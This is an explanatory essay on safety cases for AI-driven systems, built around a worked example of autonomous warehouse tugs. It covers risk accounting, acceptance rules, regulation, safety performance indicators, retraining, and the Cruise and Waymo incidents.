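Practitioners seem unconvinced by numerical measures of confidence. Diemert, Shortt and Weber studied how 19 of them gain confidence in an assurance case, and found doubts that a nuanced judgement could be "reduced to a number". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that at most two of the 19 named Assurance 2.0 as a method they used, but adopts it because it may help to compare arguments.

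A more useful experiment would be to plant known flaws in realistic cases and count how many of them reviewers find with and without a method such as Assurance 2.0. This would show whether the method improves reviews, though it still wouldn't measure how many accidents the method prevents.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

Language models can draft claims and list defeaters in minutes. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, tested how accurately one could translate real safety claims into a simple logical form that software can check:

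| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Small differences, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning altered or lost | 36 | 13% |

At that rate, about eight of 60 claims would be mistranslated. The model, Google's Gemini Pro, often dropped qualifiers. For the tug, "stops for people in moderate rain" might become "stops for people in rain", which removes the limit on how much rain the tug can safely operate in. Translating the result back into English exposes many such losses, but not all. If the model turns "someone performed an assessment" into "the assessment is adequate", the translation back will repeat the mistake.

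Bloomfield also asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to a case for a project called HARDENS. Both found the main kinds of risk, and each added some that the other missed. Neither found the defeater he considered most important, though they found its general class. From the overlap between their lists, he estimated that they had found about 40 of roughly 70 possible defeaters. He calls this estimate speculative and warns that models with similar training data aren't independent.

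A long list of doubts can also hide the one that matters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes the model-based tools of the time as promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) covers the review of complete cases, which it found no earlier tool had tried to automate. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a company should measure that on its own claims before relying on the models.

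Bloomfield's deeper worry is that engineers come to understand their system partly by struggling to write its case. If a model writes the tug's case, the company may get a tidy document and never discover that its 60 cells left out ice.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer of any extension argument can start with these:

- Which tested conditions does the argument start from, and exactly which untested ones does it reach?
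- How could all the evidence be accurate and the claim still be false?
- Which premise makes the step follow, and what evidence supports that premise?
- Do the untested conditions combine difficulties that the tests contained only separately?
- Did the component named in the claim produce the results, or did something else help it?
- How likely would the same evidence be if the system were ten times more dangerous than claimed?
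- Who tried to prove the argument wrong, and why did they dismiss each doubt?
- If the argument is wrong, how many people could be hurt before anyone notices?

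## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures, including risk from conditions nobody examined. Even after a careful review, the AI and the scanner will occasionally miss the same person, and some doubts will remain. Someone at the company has to add up this risk and decide whether to expose the staff to it.

### Adding up the tug's risk

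| Source of risk | Calculation | Strikes per million hours | What the company measured | What it judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested conditions | Nearly all hours × 0.2 | 0.2 | The AI's record; the scanner's miss rate | The value of simulated hours; how often one condition defeats both AI and scanner |
| Untested conditions | 2% of hours × 10 | 0.2 | The share of hours | The strike rate |
| Unnoticed excursions | 0.1% of hours × 100 | 0.1 | Nothing yet | Both figures |
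| Total | | 0.5 | | |

The target is 1, so the tugs seem to pass, with 0.5 left for hazards that nobody has identified.

The first entry comes from the monitor formula. The AI fails to stop for someone at most 10 times per million hours, and the scanner stops the tug in all but about 2% of those cases. But the limit of 10 counts 270,000 simulated hours as if they were real. If only the 30,000 site hours count, the limit rises to 100, the first entry becomes 2.0 and the total becomes 2.3, so the first entry alone makes the case fail. Even if a fifth of the simulated hours counted, the total would be about 1, leaving nothing for unidentified hazards. The company already knows that its simulated rain is too easy, so a reviewer has good reason to refuse full credit for the simulated hours.

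The second entry depends on an extension argument. Someone enters a tug's path about once in ten hours, so 10 strikes per million hours means that the AI and the scanner together miss one person in 10,000. If the argument is wrong and the AI always fails in the six untested cells, the scanner still makes most of the stops, but this entry rises from 0.2 to about 40. At 99% confidence in the argument, the entry is:

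0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 40 = 0.6

The total is then 0.9, which only just passes. At 98% confidence it is about 1.3, and the tugs fail.

The third entry is the smallest and the easiest to challenge. The 0.1%, or ten hours a year, is a guess, because nobody can log an unnoticed excursion. An engineer could check it by comparing 3,000 randomly chosen hours of operation with an independent rain gauge and speed record. If none of those hours contained an excursion, the 3/*n* rule would limit the share to 0.1%. The strike rate of 100 is harder to support. It means that the tugs miss only one person in 1,000 while outside the envelope, even though the sensors are blind in heavy rain. If the tugs missed one person in ten during those hours, this entry alone would be 10. The company can defend the 100 only if most unnoticed excursions are slight, such as rain just over the limit.

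The total also combines a 95% upper limit on the AI's failure rate with someone's best guess at the strike rate during excursions, so it is neither an upper limit nor a best estimate. The person who signs should see a high and a low figure for each entry.

### An allowance for unidentified hazards

The company got the 0.5 it left for unidentified hazards by subtracting the risk of the hazards it knew about from its target, not by estimating the risk of the unidentified ones. The same method would give a larger allowance to a company that had a looser target or had looked less carefully for hazards.

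The operating record is too short to confirm the allowance for unidentified causes. It would include any strike from such a cause, but 30,000 hours without a strike show only that the overall rate is at most 100 per million hours, which is 200 times the allowance.

Accident reports can provide some support for the allowance for unlisted causes. Suppose an engineer takes 20 reports from similar sites, which the hazard team hasn't seen, and finds that 16 of the causes are on the company's list and four are not. If hazards on this site follow the same pattern, unlisted causes add a quarter to the risk from listed ones, or about 0.13 strikes per million hours. An allowance of 0.5 would be nearly four times that estimate. But those accidents involved human drivers, so the reports include no cases where an AI overlooked someone a human driver would have noticed.

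An allowance supported in this way is better than none, because a total of 0.5 with no allowance implies that the hazard list is complete. The company can also point to protections that work whatever the cause, such as low speed. But a reviewer should disregard an allowance that comes only from subtraction, and should ask how large the allowance would have to be for the company to refuse to run the tugs.

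### Four rules for accepting risk

A total means nothing without a rule for judging it. Four rules are common, and each requires something different from an extension argument:

| Rule | The tugs are acceptable if | What the company must argue about the six untested cells |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | They strike at most one person per million hours | The strike rate there is below a stated figure, with stated confidence |
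| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Further protection would cost far more than it is worth | Testing the cells, or parking the tugs in those conditions, isn't worth the cost |
| No worse than what is replaced | They strike no more people than human drivers did | Human drivers also struck people on wet nights, at least as often |
| Benefit against risk | Their benefits outweigh the harm they may do | Failures there do limited harm, and the benefits still occur there |

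Fixed limits often apply to each person's risk. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, puts the limit at about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers, except in unusual jobs, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. A chance below one in a million counts as broadly acceptable. Suppose 100 people work on the tug site. At the target rate the fleet strikes 0.01 people a year, so each worker has an average chance of 1 in 10,000 of being struck in a year. Even if every strike were fatal, that risk would be well below the limit for workers but above the broadly acceptable level.

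Between those levels, British practice requires the company to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It may reject a protective measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the barrier around the repair area would cost £60,000, last ten years and prevent 0.2 strikes per million hours. The fleet drives 100,000 hours in that time, so the barrier would prevent 0.02 strikes, at a cost of £3 million per strike prevented. In its appraisals, the British government values preventing one death at roughly £2 million. The cost per strike prevented is higher than that, but not grossly so, so the company should probably build the barrier.

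ALARP also makes an extension argument harder to justify when the missing evidence would take little work to collect. If the crew hosed a road after dark and the AI stopped in all of 600 varied encounters, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 1 in 200. Together with the scanner, that would support the assumed figure of one miss in 10,000. The test would take about 50 hours, so a company that offers an argument instead will struggle to show that testing wasn't reasonably practicable.

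A fixed limit and ALARP work best together, because a company that has done everything practicable may still have an AI that misses too many people, and one that has met its limit may still have ignored a cheap departure button. Developers can support an ALARP claim with records of what they tried and when further effort stopped producing improvement, but they can support a claim to have met the fixed limit only with tests on new data, run after they have stopped changing the network.

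Stating the rules openly also makes clear what "sufficient" means. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, report an objection to AMLAS, the University of York method, on this point. A claim that a system is sufficiently safe rests on claims that the training data are sufficiently good and the model is sufficiently correct. But how good the data must be depends on how correct the model is, so a reviewer can't judge the two claims separately.

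The third rule, that the system be no worse than what it replaces, needs good data about the past. Suppose people drove tractors on the company's sites for 500,000 hours and struck one person. The estimated rate is 2 per million hours, but the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 11. Even if the tugs' rate were exactly 0.5, the company couldn't tell from that record whether they were safer than the drivers. The rule also can't be applied when nobody did the job before.

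French railway engineers call their version of this rule GAMAB, short for the French for "globally at least as good". "Globally" means that the risk can rise in one part of the system if it falls by at least as much elsewhere.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2024) gives an example of weighing benefit against risk. Workers handle radioactive material through gloves fixed into the wall of a sealed box. If an AI does this work instead, it might damage the box, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers avoid. An extension argument for such a system has to show that its mistakes stay small, but it doesn't have to show that they are rare.

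### What approvers want to see

| Sector | Main test for the remaining risk | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| British defence | Whether the ministry can tolerate the risk, including weaknesses in the assurance itself | Responsible officials in the ministry |
| Nuclear | Whether the operator has shown adequate control of the risks | The operator, subject to the national regulator |
| Machinery in the EU | Whether the overall residual risk is acceptable | The manufacturer, and for some products an independent body |
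| Medical devices | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | The manufacturer, and for most higher-risk devices a regulator or independent body |
| Automated vehicles | Usually a comparison with human drivers | A national authority or, traditionally in the US, the manufacturer |

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, adds a kind of risk that the tug's account leaves out. "Assurance risk" is the risk in the assurance process itself, which may come from imprecise requirements, excessive complexity, or behaviour that is unpredictable or changes over time. Suppose two fleets strike equally few people, but one has a fixed network and the other retrains its network every night. The second has a higher assurance risk because earlier test results may not apply after retraining. Under the directive, project teams must not adopt AI where this risk is too high. The ministry sets no threshold,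 so a team has to explain why its own doubts are tolerable.

Other paragraphs are more permissive. A system may tolerate some wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable, for example when the tug mistakes a van for a trailer but still stops. A team may also argue that the AI adds no more risk than the technology or people it replaces. In the ministry's route-planning example, the risk of failure should be no greater than when humans planned the routes. For likely excursions, the team has to consider whether the system should stop safely or keep working. An aircraft under attack may have to keep working, and its ability to do so is much harder to support with evidence from normal flights.

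Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes the Defence AI Centre's 2026 handbook for people who apply the directive. It has a process map of the evidence they need and the routes for referring a decision upwards, including to Senior Responsible Officers and Responsible AI Senior Officers, who are accountable for AI ethics and compliance in their part of the ministry. Suppliers don't have to appoint such an officer, but according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), AI that the ministry buys has to meet the same standards as AI it develops.

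In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published a review of the difficulties in applying the directive. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* includes part of the abstract, which lists eight areas of difficulty, starting with whether the evidence and argument are adequate. Cockburn and Farrow interpreted the directive's requirements and did not follow projects through approval, so their review can show where teams will need more guidance but not how often officials accept weak cases.

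Nuclear regulators are more sceptical of reliability figures for AI. The three regulators wrote in 2024 that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They would probably object to the first line of the tug's account, which relies on such a figure. They suggest tolerating the consequences of failure, or relying on a separate system that is reliable enough.

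The tug company can't easily follow this advice. If it doesn't count on the AI to prevent any strikes, a scanner that misses one person in 100 would allow 1,000 strikes per million hours. To meet the target alone, the scanner could miss only one person in 100,000. The company would have to find a far better scanner or keep people out of the tugs' path.

The regulators also warn about indirect risk. If an AI recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbines, the turbines may trip more often and force the reactor to shut down. Each shutdown places another demand on the protection system, even though the AI doesn't act on the reactor directly. Their paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and approval by one regulator wouldn't bind the others.

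Nuclear regulators, operators and technology developers have also practised with a mock case, an AI that looks for anomalies in live data from a plant's sensors. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *AI in nuclear operations*, its proposed uses ranged from detecting faults early to justifying operation closer to the plant's limits. These uses call for very different evidence. An early warning adds protection, and operators still have their old alarms if the AI misses a fault. Running closer to the limits uses up safety margin, so a missed fault could do more harm than before. The tug company would also use up safety margin if it used the AI's good record to justify raising the speed limit from 10 to 12 km/h.

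Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants wanted conventional rules or physics models to check the AI's output for high-stakes decisions. They also wanted tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants considered an explanation of the AI's output insufficient by itself where safety is at stake. Because the case was hypothetical, it shows what regulators would ask for without setting a precedent for what they would accept.

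The rules closest to the tug are those for machinery. Wolny and colleagues explain that under the EU's AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system has to identify its risks, reduce them and judge the overall residual risk acceptable. The Act gives no figure for this. Whether an AI that detects people counts as high-risk may depend on whether a suitable technical standard exists, because without one the maker may need an outside assessment, and that requirement helps put the product in the high-risk class. Two identical tugs could thus fall into different classes because a standards committee finished its work between their launches. (The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.)

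Safety cases are rare in machinery, and Wolny and colleagues caution that following the available guidance can hardly guarantee that an assessor will accept one. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which draws on workshops with people involved in certification, identifies part of the problem. Different auditors would ideally reach the same verdict on the same case, but they have no agreed criteria for doing so, and they need expertise in both safety and data science. For the tug, one auditor might count all the simulated hours and get a total of 0.5, while another might count none and get 2.3.

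Medical regulators compare risk with benefit. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to weigh the overall residual risk against the benefits of the intended use. Many devices instead reach the American market after the maker shows that they are as safe and effective as a device already on sale. In either case, the maker may need an extension argument for the benefit as well as the risk. The tumour-detecting networks in the WILDS experiment were less accurate at an unfamiliar hospital, so they would have missed more tumours there and helped fewer patients.

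Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter standard than matching the average driver. A 2022 EU regulation on automated driving suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, but lets manufacturers justify other criteria. In the United States, carmakers have traditionally certified their own vehicles against federal standards, though some states require permits for driverless operation. A company like Waymo therefore largely sets its own safety threshold for releasing new software, which makes its choice of human benchmark especially important.

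### When the average falls but someone's risk rises

All these comparisons can hide who gets hurt. Suppose the human-driven tractors really did strike two people per million hours and the tugs strike 0.5:

| People struck per million hours | Human drivers | Tugs |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Everyone else | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The AI-driven tugs cut total risk by three-quarters but triple the risk to mechanics, because the AI is worse than human drivers at noticing people who are kneeling. The tugs easily pass GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.

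That result is defensible. If the company refuses to use the tugs to protect the mechanics, everyone else faces a risk more than nine times as high, and more people will be hurt. Those people are as real as the mechanics, even though nobody knows in advance who they will be. Any workplace change will also raise somebody's risk slightly, so a rule that no one's risk may ever rise would prevent most safety improvements.

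The opposing view is that the mechanics didn't agree to this exchange and may gain nothing from it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) addresses this concern in the top-level argument of its balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) safety case, which is about justice. The company must show that benefits, tolerable residual risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected, that no group bears only risk while others benefit, and that the AI doesn't entrench existing inequalities. The technical arguments about the system and its AI model support this justice argument.

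This changes what a complete extension argument must include. For an average, the company only needs to show that the AI misses one person in 10,000 on wet nights. For the justice argument, it also has to find out who is on the road on those nights. If it is nearly always the same two cleaners, the company can't average their risk across 100 staff.

Real data can raise the same question. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's comparison, Waymo's taxis had a much lower crash rate than human drivers overall, but too few crashes involved cyclists to show whether the taxis were also safer for them.

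The weak point of the BIG argument is the word "equitable", which has no numerical definition. Habli and colleagues suggest justifying trade-offs through reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements of particular cases until the two agree. Two reviewers can do this honestly and reach different answers. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. One method they describe is to gather social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns from the people affected, write them as rules and use software to find conflicts. For a robot that helps people dress, privacy may conflict with the monitoring that keeps the user safe. The software can find the conflict, but people still have to decide which concern matters more.

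Setting a risk limit for each group settles some of these disputes. If ten mechanics suffered every strike the target allows, and every strike killed, each would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, the most that the Health and Safety Executive considers tolerable for workers. The fleet's overall strike rate would be unchanged. At 0.3 strikes per million hours, though, each mechanic's risk is at most 3 in 10,000 a year, so the tugs meet the limit, although the mechanics still have grounds for complaint.

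The barrier around the repair area is a better answer. If all the strikes it prevents would have hit mechanics, it returns their rate to 0.1, and nobody has to decide how much of their safety to trade for everyone else's. The company might have hesitated to spend £3 million per strike prevented when it was looking only at the average. It should also consult the mechanics, who may know a cheaper place to put the barrier.

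## Keeping the case valid after deployment

When the company accepts the remaining risk, it is relying on predictions. Its total of 0.5 strikes per million hours assumes that someone enters a tug's path about once in ten hours, that the AI fails to stop for a person at most once in 100,000 hours, and that unnoticed excursions take up at most 0.1% of operating time. Once the tugs are in service, evidence against any of these predictions may appear on any working day. If nobody is checking for it, the company may rely on the case for years after it has stopped being true.

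At 10,000 hours a year, the fleet would have to run for 300 years without a strike to confirm that it meets its target. Counting strikes is therefore impractical, and the company has to watch for less serious events that happen more often.

### An indicator for each assumption

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to do this with safety performance indicators (SPIs). *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard ties each SPI to a claim in the safety case. Each SPI compares a measurement with a limit set in advance, and the claim is treated as false if the measurement crosses that limit.

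An SPI differs from an ordinary performance figure because it is linked to a claim in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the example of how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. Similarly, the tug company will want to know how many trailers it moves per hour, but no claim in its safety case depends on that number.

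For the tugs, a first set of indicators might look like this:

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI fails to stop for someone at most once in 100,000 hours | Scanner stops for a person the AI had missed | Two in twelve months | All tugs drop to 5 km/h, with attendants |
| Someone enters a tug's path about once in ten hours | Encounters in the tugs' logs | More than 110 in a month | Recalculate the risk |
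| Unnoticed excursions take up at most 0.1% of hours | Hours outside the limits, according to a separate rain gauge and speed record | More than ten in a year | Set the rain alarm to go off earlier |
| The scanner is on whenever a tug moves | The scanner's own log | One minute off | Park that tug |
| Mechanics replace tyres and brake pads in time | Overdue checks | One | That tug runs at 5 km/h |

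*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* would add a deadline for each action and the name of whoever has to confirm that it happened. Both are worth having, because a threshold that only triggers an email to a shared inbox doesn't ensure that anyone acts.

UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which warn of harm before it happens. Under the standard, developers must not rely on lagging indicators alone. All five indicators in the table are leading indicators of strikes.

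### Two stops in a year

The first threshold comes from a short calculation. If the AI fails once in 100,000 hours, the expected number of failures in a year of 10,000 hours is 0.1. The chance of two or more is then:

1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1) = 0.0047

A fleet that meets the claim has about a 0.5% chance of two or more such stops in one year. If the AI were ten times worse than claimed, the chance would be 26%, more than 50 times as high. Two such stops in one year are therefore strong evidence against the claim. A single stop is weaker evidence, since a fleet that meets the claim has a 9.5% chance of at least one each year, but it is still worth a full investigation.

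A year below the threshold is much weaker evidence, because an AI ten times worse than claimed would stay below it in 74% of years. The company therefore also needs a measurement from every encounter, such as the distance at which the AI first detects the person. The fleet has about 1,000 encounters a year, or 250 a quarter. Suppose tests suggested that the AI would detect 1 person in 100 too late, at less than 5 m. If that rate held in use, the chance of seven or more late detections in a quarter would be only 1.4%. If the rate had tripled, the chance would be 62%, so the company would probably notice within half a year.

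Late detections are useful only if they predict misses. UL 4600 highly recommends comparing the predictions of leading indicators with later results from lagging ones, and adjusting the leading indicators to match. Strikes are too rare for this comparison, so the company would have to check late detections against scanner stops instead.

Counting scanner stops also takes work. The fleet may stop 1,000 times a year for boxes and plastic bags, and someone has to review the video to find the one or two stops that involved a person. More seriously, when the scanner also misses a person, neither log records the failure, and these are the failures that end in a strike. Fixed cameras at a few crossings would give the company a separate record to compare with the logs.

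### What the indicators can miss

Ratiu and colleagues looked for ways an argument based on SPIs could fail. A crossed threshold shows that a claim is false, but a claim can be false without its indicator crossing the threshold. A large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator. And a warning may come too late for anyone to act on it.

Their remedy is a second layer of indicators, called meta-SPIs, to check the first. One tracks accidents that happened although no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold. If a tug strikes someone in a month when detection distances, scanner logs and brake checks were all normal, the company learns that it was measuring the wrong things. This is a sensible check, but it reveals the gap only after an injury. Another tracks problems at a higher level of the case that came without any warning lower down, so it might reveal the gap after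 a near miss. Ratiu and colleagues describe the set as incomplete and don't report a trial of it.

The thresholds can also be too generous. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), UL 4600 leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case. A company with a lax target can therefore have a full set of indicators that all meet their thresholds.

### Widening the envelope in stages

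Good results will tempt the company to do more with the tugs. Barker and colleagues proposed relaxing the limits on autonomous ships in stages, but they give no figures for when to move from one stage to the next. They point out that the safety target for the AI has to rise as people hand over more decisions, because fewer human checks remain to catch its mistakes.

Suppose the company wants its tugs to spend 5% of their hours serving a new loading yard, where visiting lorry drivers walk about and someone enters a tug's path once an hour, ten times as often as elsewhere. If the AI and scanner perform exactly as they do elsewhere, the tugs will strike ten times as many people per hour in the yard, and the fleet's total will rise from 0.5 to about 0.7 people struck per million hours. The company can calculate this before it sends any tugs there.

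| Stage | Conditions in the yard | Evidence needed to move on | Rule for retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dummies only, 10 km/h | 600 varied encounters without an AI miss; detection distances as long as on the old roads | Any miss: fix the cause and start again |
| 2 | Lorry drivers present, 5 km/h, attendant with a stop button | 300 encounters in which neither the scanner nor the attendant had to stop for a person the AI had missed | One such stop: back to stage 1 |
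| 3 | No attendant, 5 km/h | Another 300 on the same terms, some of them in rain and after dark | One such stop: back to stage 2 |
| 4 | 10 km/h | The usual indicators apply | One such stop in a year: back to stage 3 |

An AI that missed 1 person in 100 would have only a 5% chance of passing stage 2. But the counts can't support the whole claim, because 600 encounters without a miss across stages 2 and 3 show only that the AI's miss rate is unlikely to be above 1 in 200. At that rate, even if the scanner independently caught 99 of every 100 people the AI missed, the yard alone could add 2.5 strikes per million fleet hours. The company is relying mainly on an extension argument, in which the detection distances give it a reason to think that the AI detects lorry drivers as well as it detects staff. The stages limit the harm if that argument is wrong.

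The company should write the rule for scaling back deployment before the first stage begins. Once deployment is under way, someone can argue that a particular stop didn't count, and customers waiting for their trailers will add pressure to continue.

Waymo twice restricted when or where its cars could drive in 2026. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, records that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because its software could let a car drive into standing water on faster roads, and that it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. In the other case, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred the cars from its freeways after several of them entered active construction zones, and that Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country.

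### After retraining

If the indicators show that the AI detects a new contractor's staff too late, and the company retrains it on pictures of them, the tugs will no longer run the network that drove 30,000 hours on the site. Even a small change in the training data can alter a network's behaviour unpredictably, so the new version may be better at detecting the contractor's staff but worse at detecting other people.

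The safe response to an update is to repeat the whole assurance process. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues consider this too costly to do every time, and propose repeating only the parts of AMLAS that a change affects. AMLAS is the University of York's method for assuring machine-learning components, which they also developed.

Their process begins before deployment, when engineers review the assumptions, context and evidence in the safety case to identify conditions that would invalidate the argument if they changed. They then assign a monitor to each condition. For example, a speech recogniser that was trained only on adult voices needs a monitor that detects when a child is speaking.

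When a monitor raises an alarm, people assess how the change affects the case. Picardi and colleagues don't expect software to do this, because it requires understanding why the monitor exists. People may decide to leave the network unchanged and restrict its use. If the network needs retraining, the engineers do it in a way that preserves as much of the old evidence as possible. With transfer learning, for example, they freeze large parts of a network and retrain only some of its layers. They would then have to justify the new images and labels, but might not have to repeat the work on the old data or the frozen layers.

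Applied to the tugs, that might give:

| Part of the case | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard list, brake tests, scanner tests | Keep, after checking that the update didn't touch them |
| Old training images and their labels | Keep |
| New images and labels | Check in full |
| Test results for the AI | Run every test again |
| 30,000 site hours | Count only with a reason to think the new version is no worse |
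| Indicators and thresholds | Review, since normal detection distances may have changed |

The fourth row is stricter than the term "transfer assurance" might suggest. A network's answers can change even when its early layers are frozen, because the retrained layers can use the same features differently for every person on the site. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for partially assuring a network that learns in increments. They propose a way to save effort but have not yet shown that it is safe.

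If the company kept its camera recordings, it can repeat tests without staging them again by playing the recordings to the new network overnight. Suppose that over 5,000 recorded encounters the new version detects people a metre earlier on average, but in four of them, all with someone carrying a ladder, it now detects the person less than 3.3 m away, which is too close for the tug to stop in time. The company would miss these four cases if it checked only the average. But the recordings show only what the cameras captured while the old network was driving, and a tug that brakes differently would have captured something else. So the company might also run the new version on the tugs for a few months, with the old one still in control.

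UL 4600 requires developers to record which version each piece of safety performance indicator (SPI) data came from, and to consider with every software update whether the indicators need to change.

### When the site changes and the software doesn't

The environment can also change while the network stays the same. For example, staff numbers might grow, a hedge might get taller, or a supplier might switch from white trailers to grey.

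Drift is hard to detect from camera images alone, and in service nobody is there to check the AI's answers. Picardi and colleagues suggest several indirect checks. A moisture sensor can show that the fog is thicker than a sign-reading network can handle. If a car's position puts it on a British motorway, a 30 mph sign is probably a mistake. A drone with six camera channels can check whether they still agree as often as they did in development. On the tug, the equivalent check is how often the AI and the scanner agree that something is in the way. If they agreed 98% of the time in tests and now agree 90% of the time, something has changed, though the agreement rate won't show which of them is wrong. The rate also won't fall if both start missing the same people.

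Some drift is easier to detect without sensors. Gatehouse staff know about a new contractor before any tug encounters one, so an entry on the visitor form may be a better indicator of drift than a statistic computed from camera images.

Researchers have also proposed safety cases that partly update themselves. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli argued for "dynamic safety cases" in 2015, though Picardi and colleagues note that the three didn't work out how to apply the idea to machine learning. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which some of the evidence in an assurance case is provisional. Developers enter a value during development, and measurements from the running system later replace it.

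For the tugs, the encounter rate could be such a value. All three entries in the company's risk account grow in proportion to it, so software could recalculate the total every night. If people started entering the tugs' path once every five hours instead of once every ten, the total would rise from 0.5 to 1.0, and the software could slow the fleet without waiting for a meeting.

The software can't detect gaps in the argument. If a fourth kind of hazard appears at the site, the software will keep multiplying the same three entries. Automatic updates could also relax the limits after a lucky year. A cautious company would let the software tighten the limits but leave any loosening to people.

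### Cruise, October 2023

In San Francisco, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over while she was underneath it. The collision exposed this kind of gap.

The failed assumption was that the software could identify the type of collision, and therefore whether moving was safe. According to Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is a reasonable fallback after a side impact.

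Hardly any indicator would have given warning. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so the expected number of such collisions by then was between 0.05 and 0.5. Engineers had a better chance of finding the problem through a hazard analysis of the fallback, in which they would consider what happens to someone under the car when it pulls over.

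The car's cameras recorded the dragging, so Cruise had the evidence within hours. Regulators took longer to get it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it first saw ended when the car stopped, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise disputed this. Cruise's lawyers later reported that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

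The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise then halted driverless operation everywhere. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars to make them stay still after such a collision. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. A safety case that relies on learning from incidents also assumes that the company will report them fully, and regulators no longer trusted Cruise to do so.

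### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and for a long time it caused no known problems at school stops. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led the software to calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove past the stop arm.

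Here the failed assumption was that a change to one part of the software would not affect how the car behaved at school buses. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing buses more often and found the cause. They began installing a fix on 5 November, 44 days after the first event, and finished on 17 November. In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. No car had hit anyone, so an indicator based on collisions would have stayed at zero.

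Outsiders also found the problem. School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record passing cars. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports.

The fix didn't end the violations. Waymo tested its software on Austin's own buses in December, but by 20 January the district had counted 24 violations, according to Ekbatani (2026) in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, describes one on 12 January in which a different safeguard failed. The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and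 the car drove past. Correcting the software's priorities couldn't prevent this, because the case also depended on a person giving the right answer. An indicator for that assumption would be the share of wrong remote answers in a sample of recordings.

Later in 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy.

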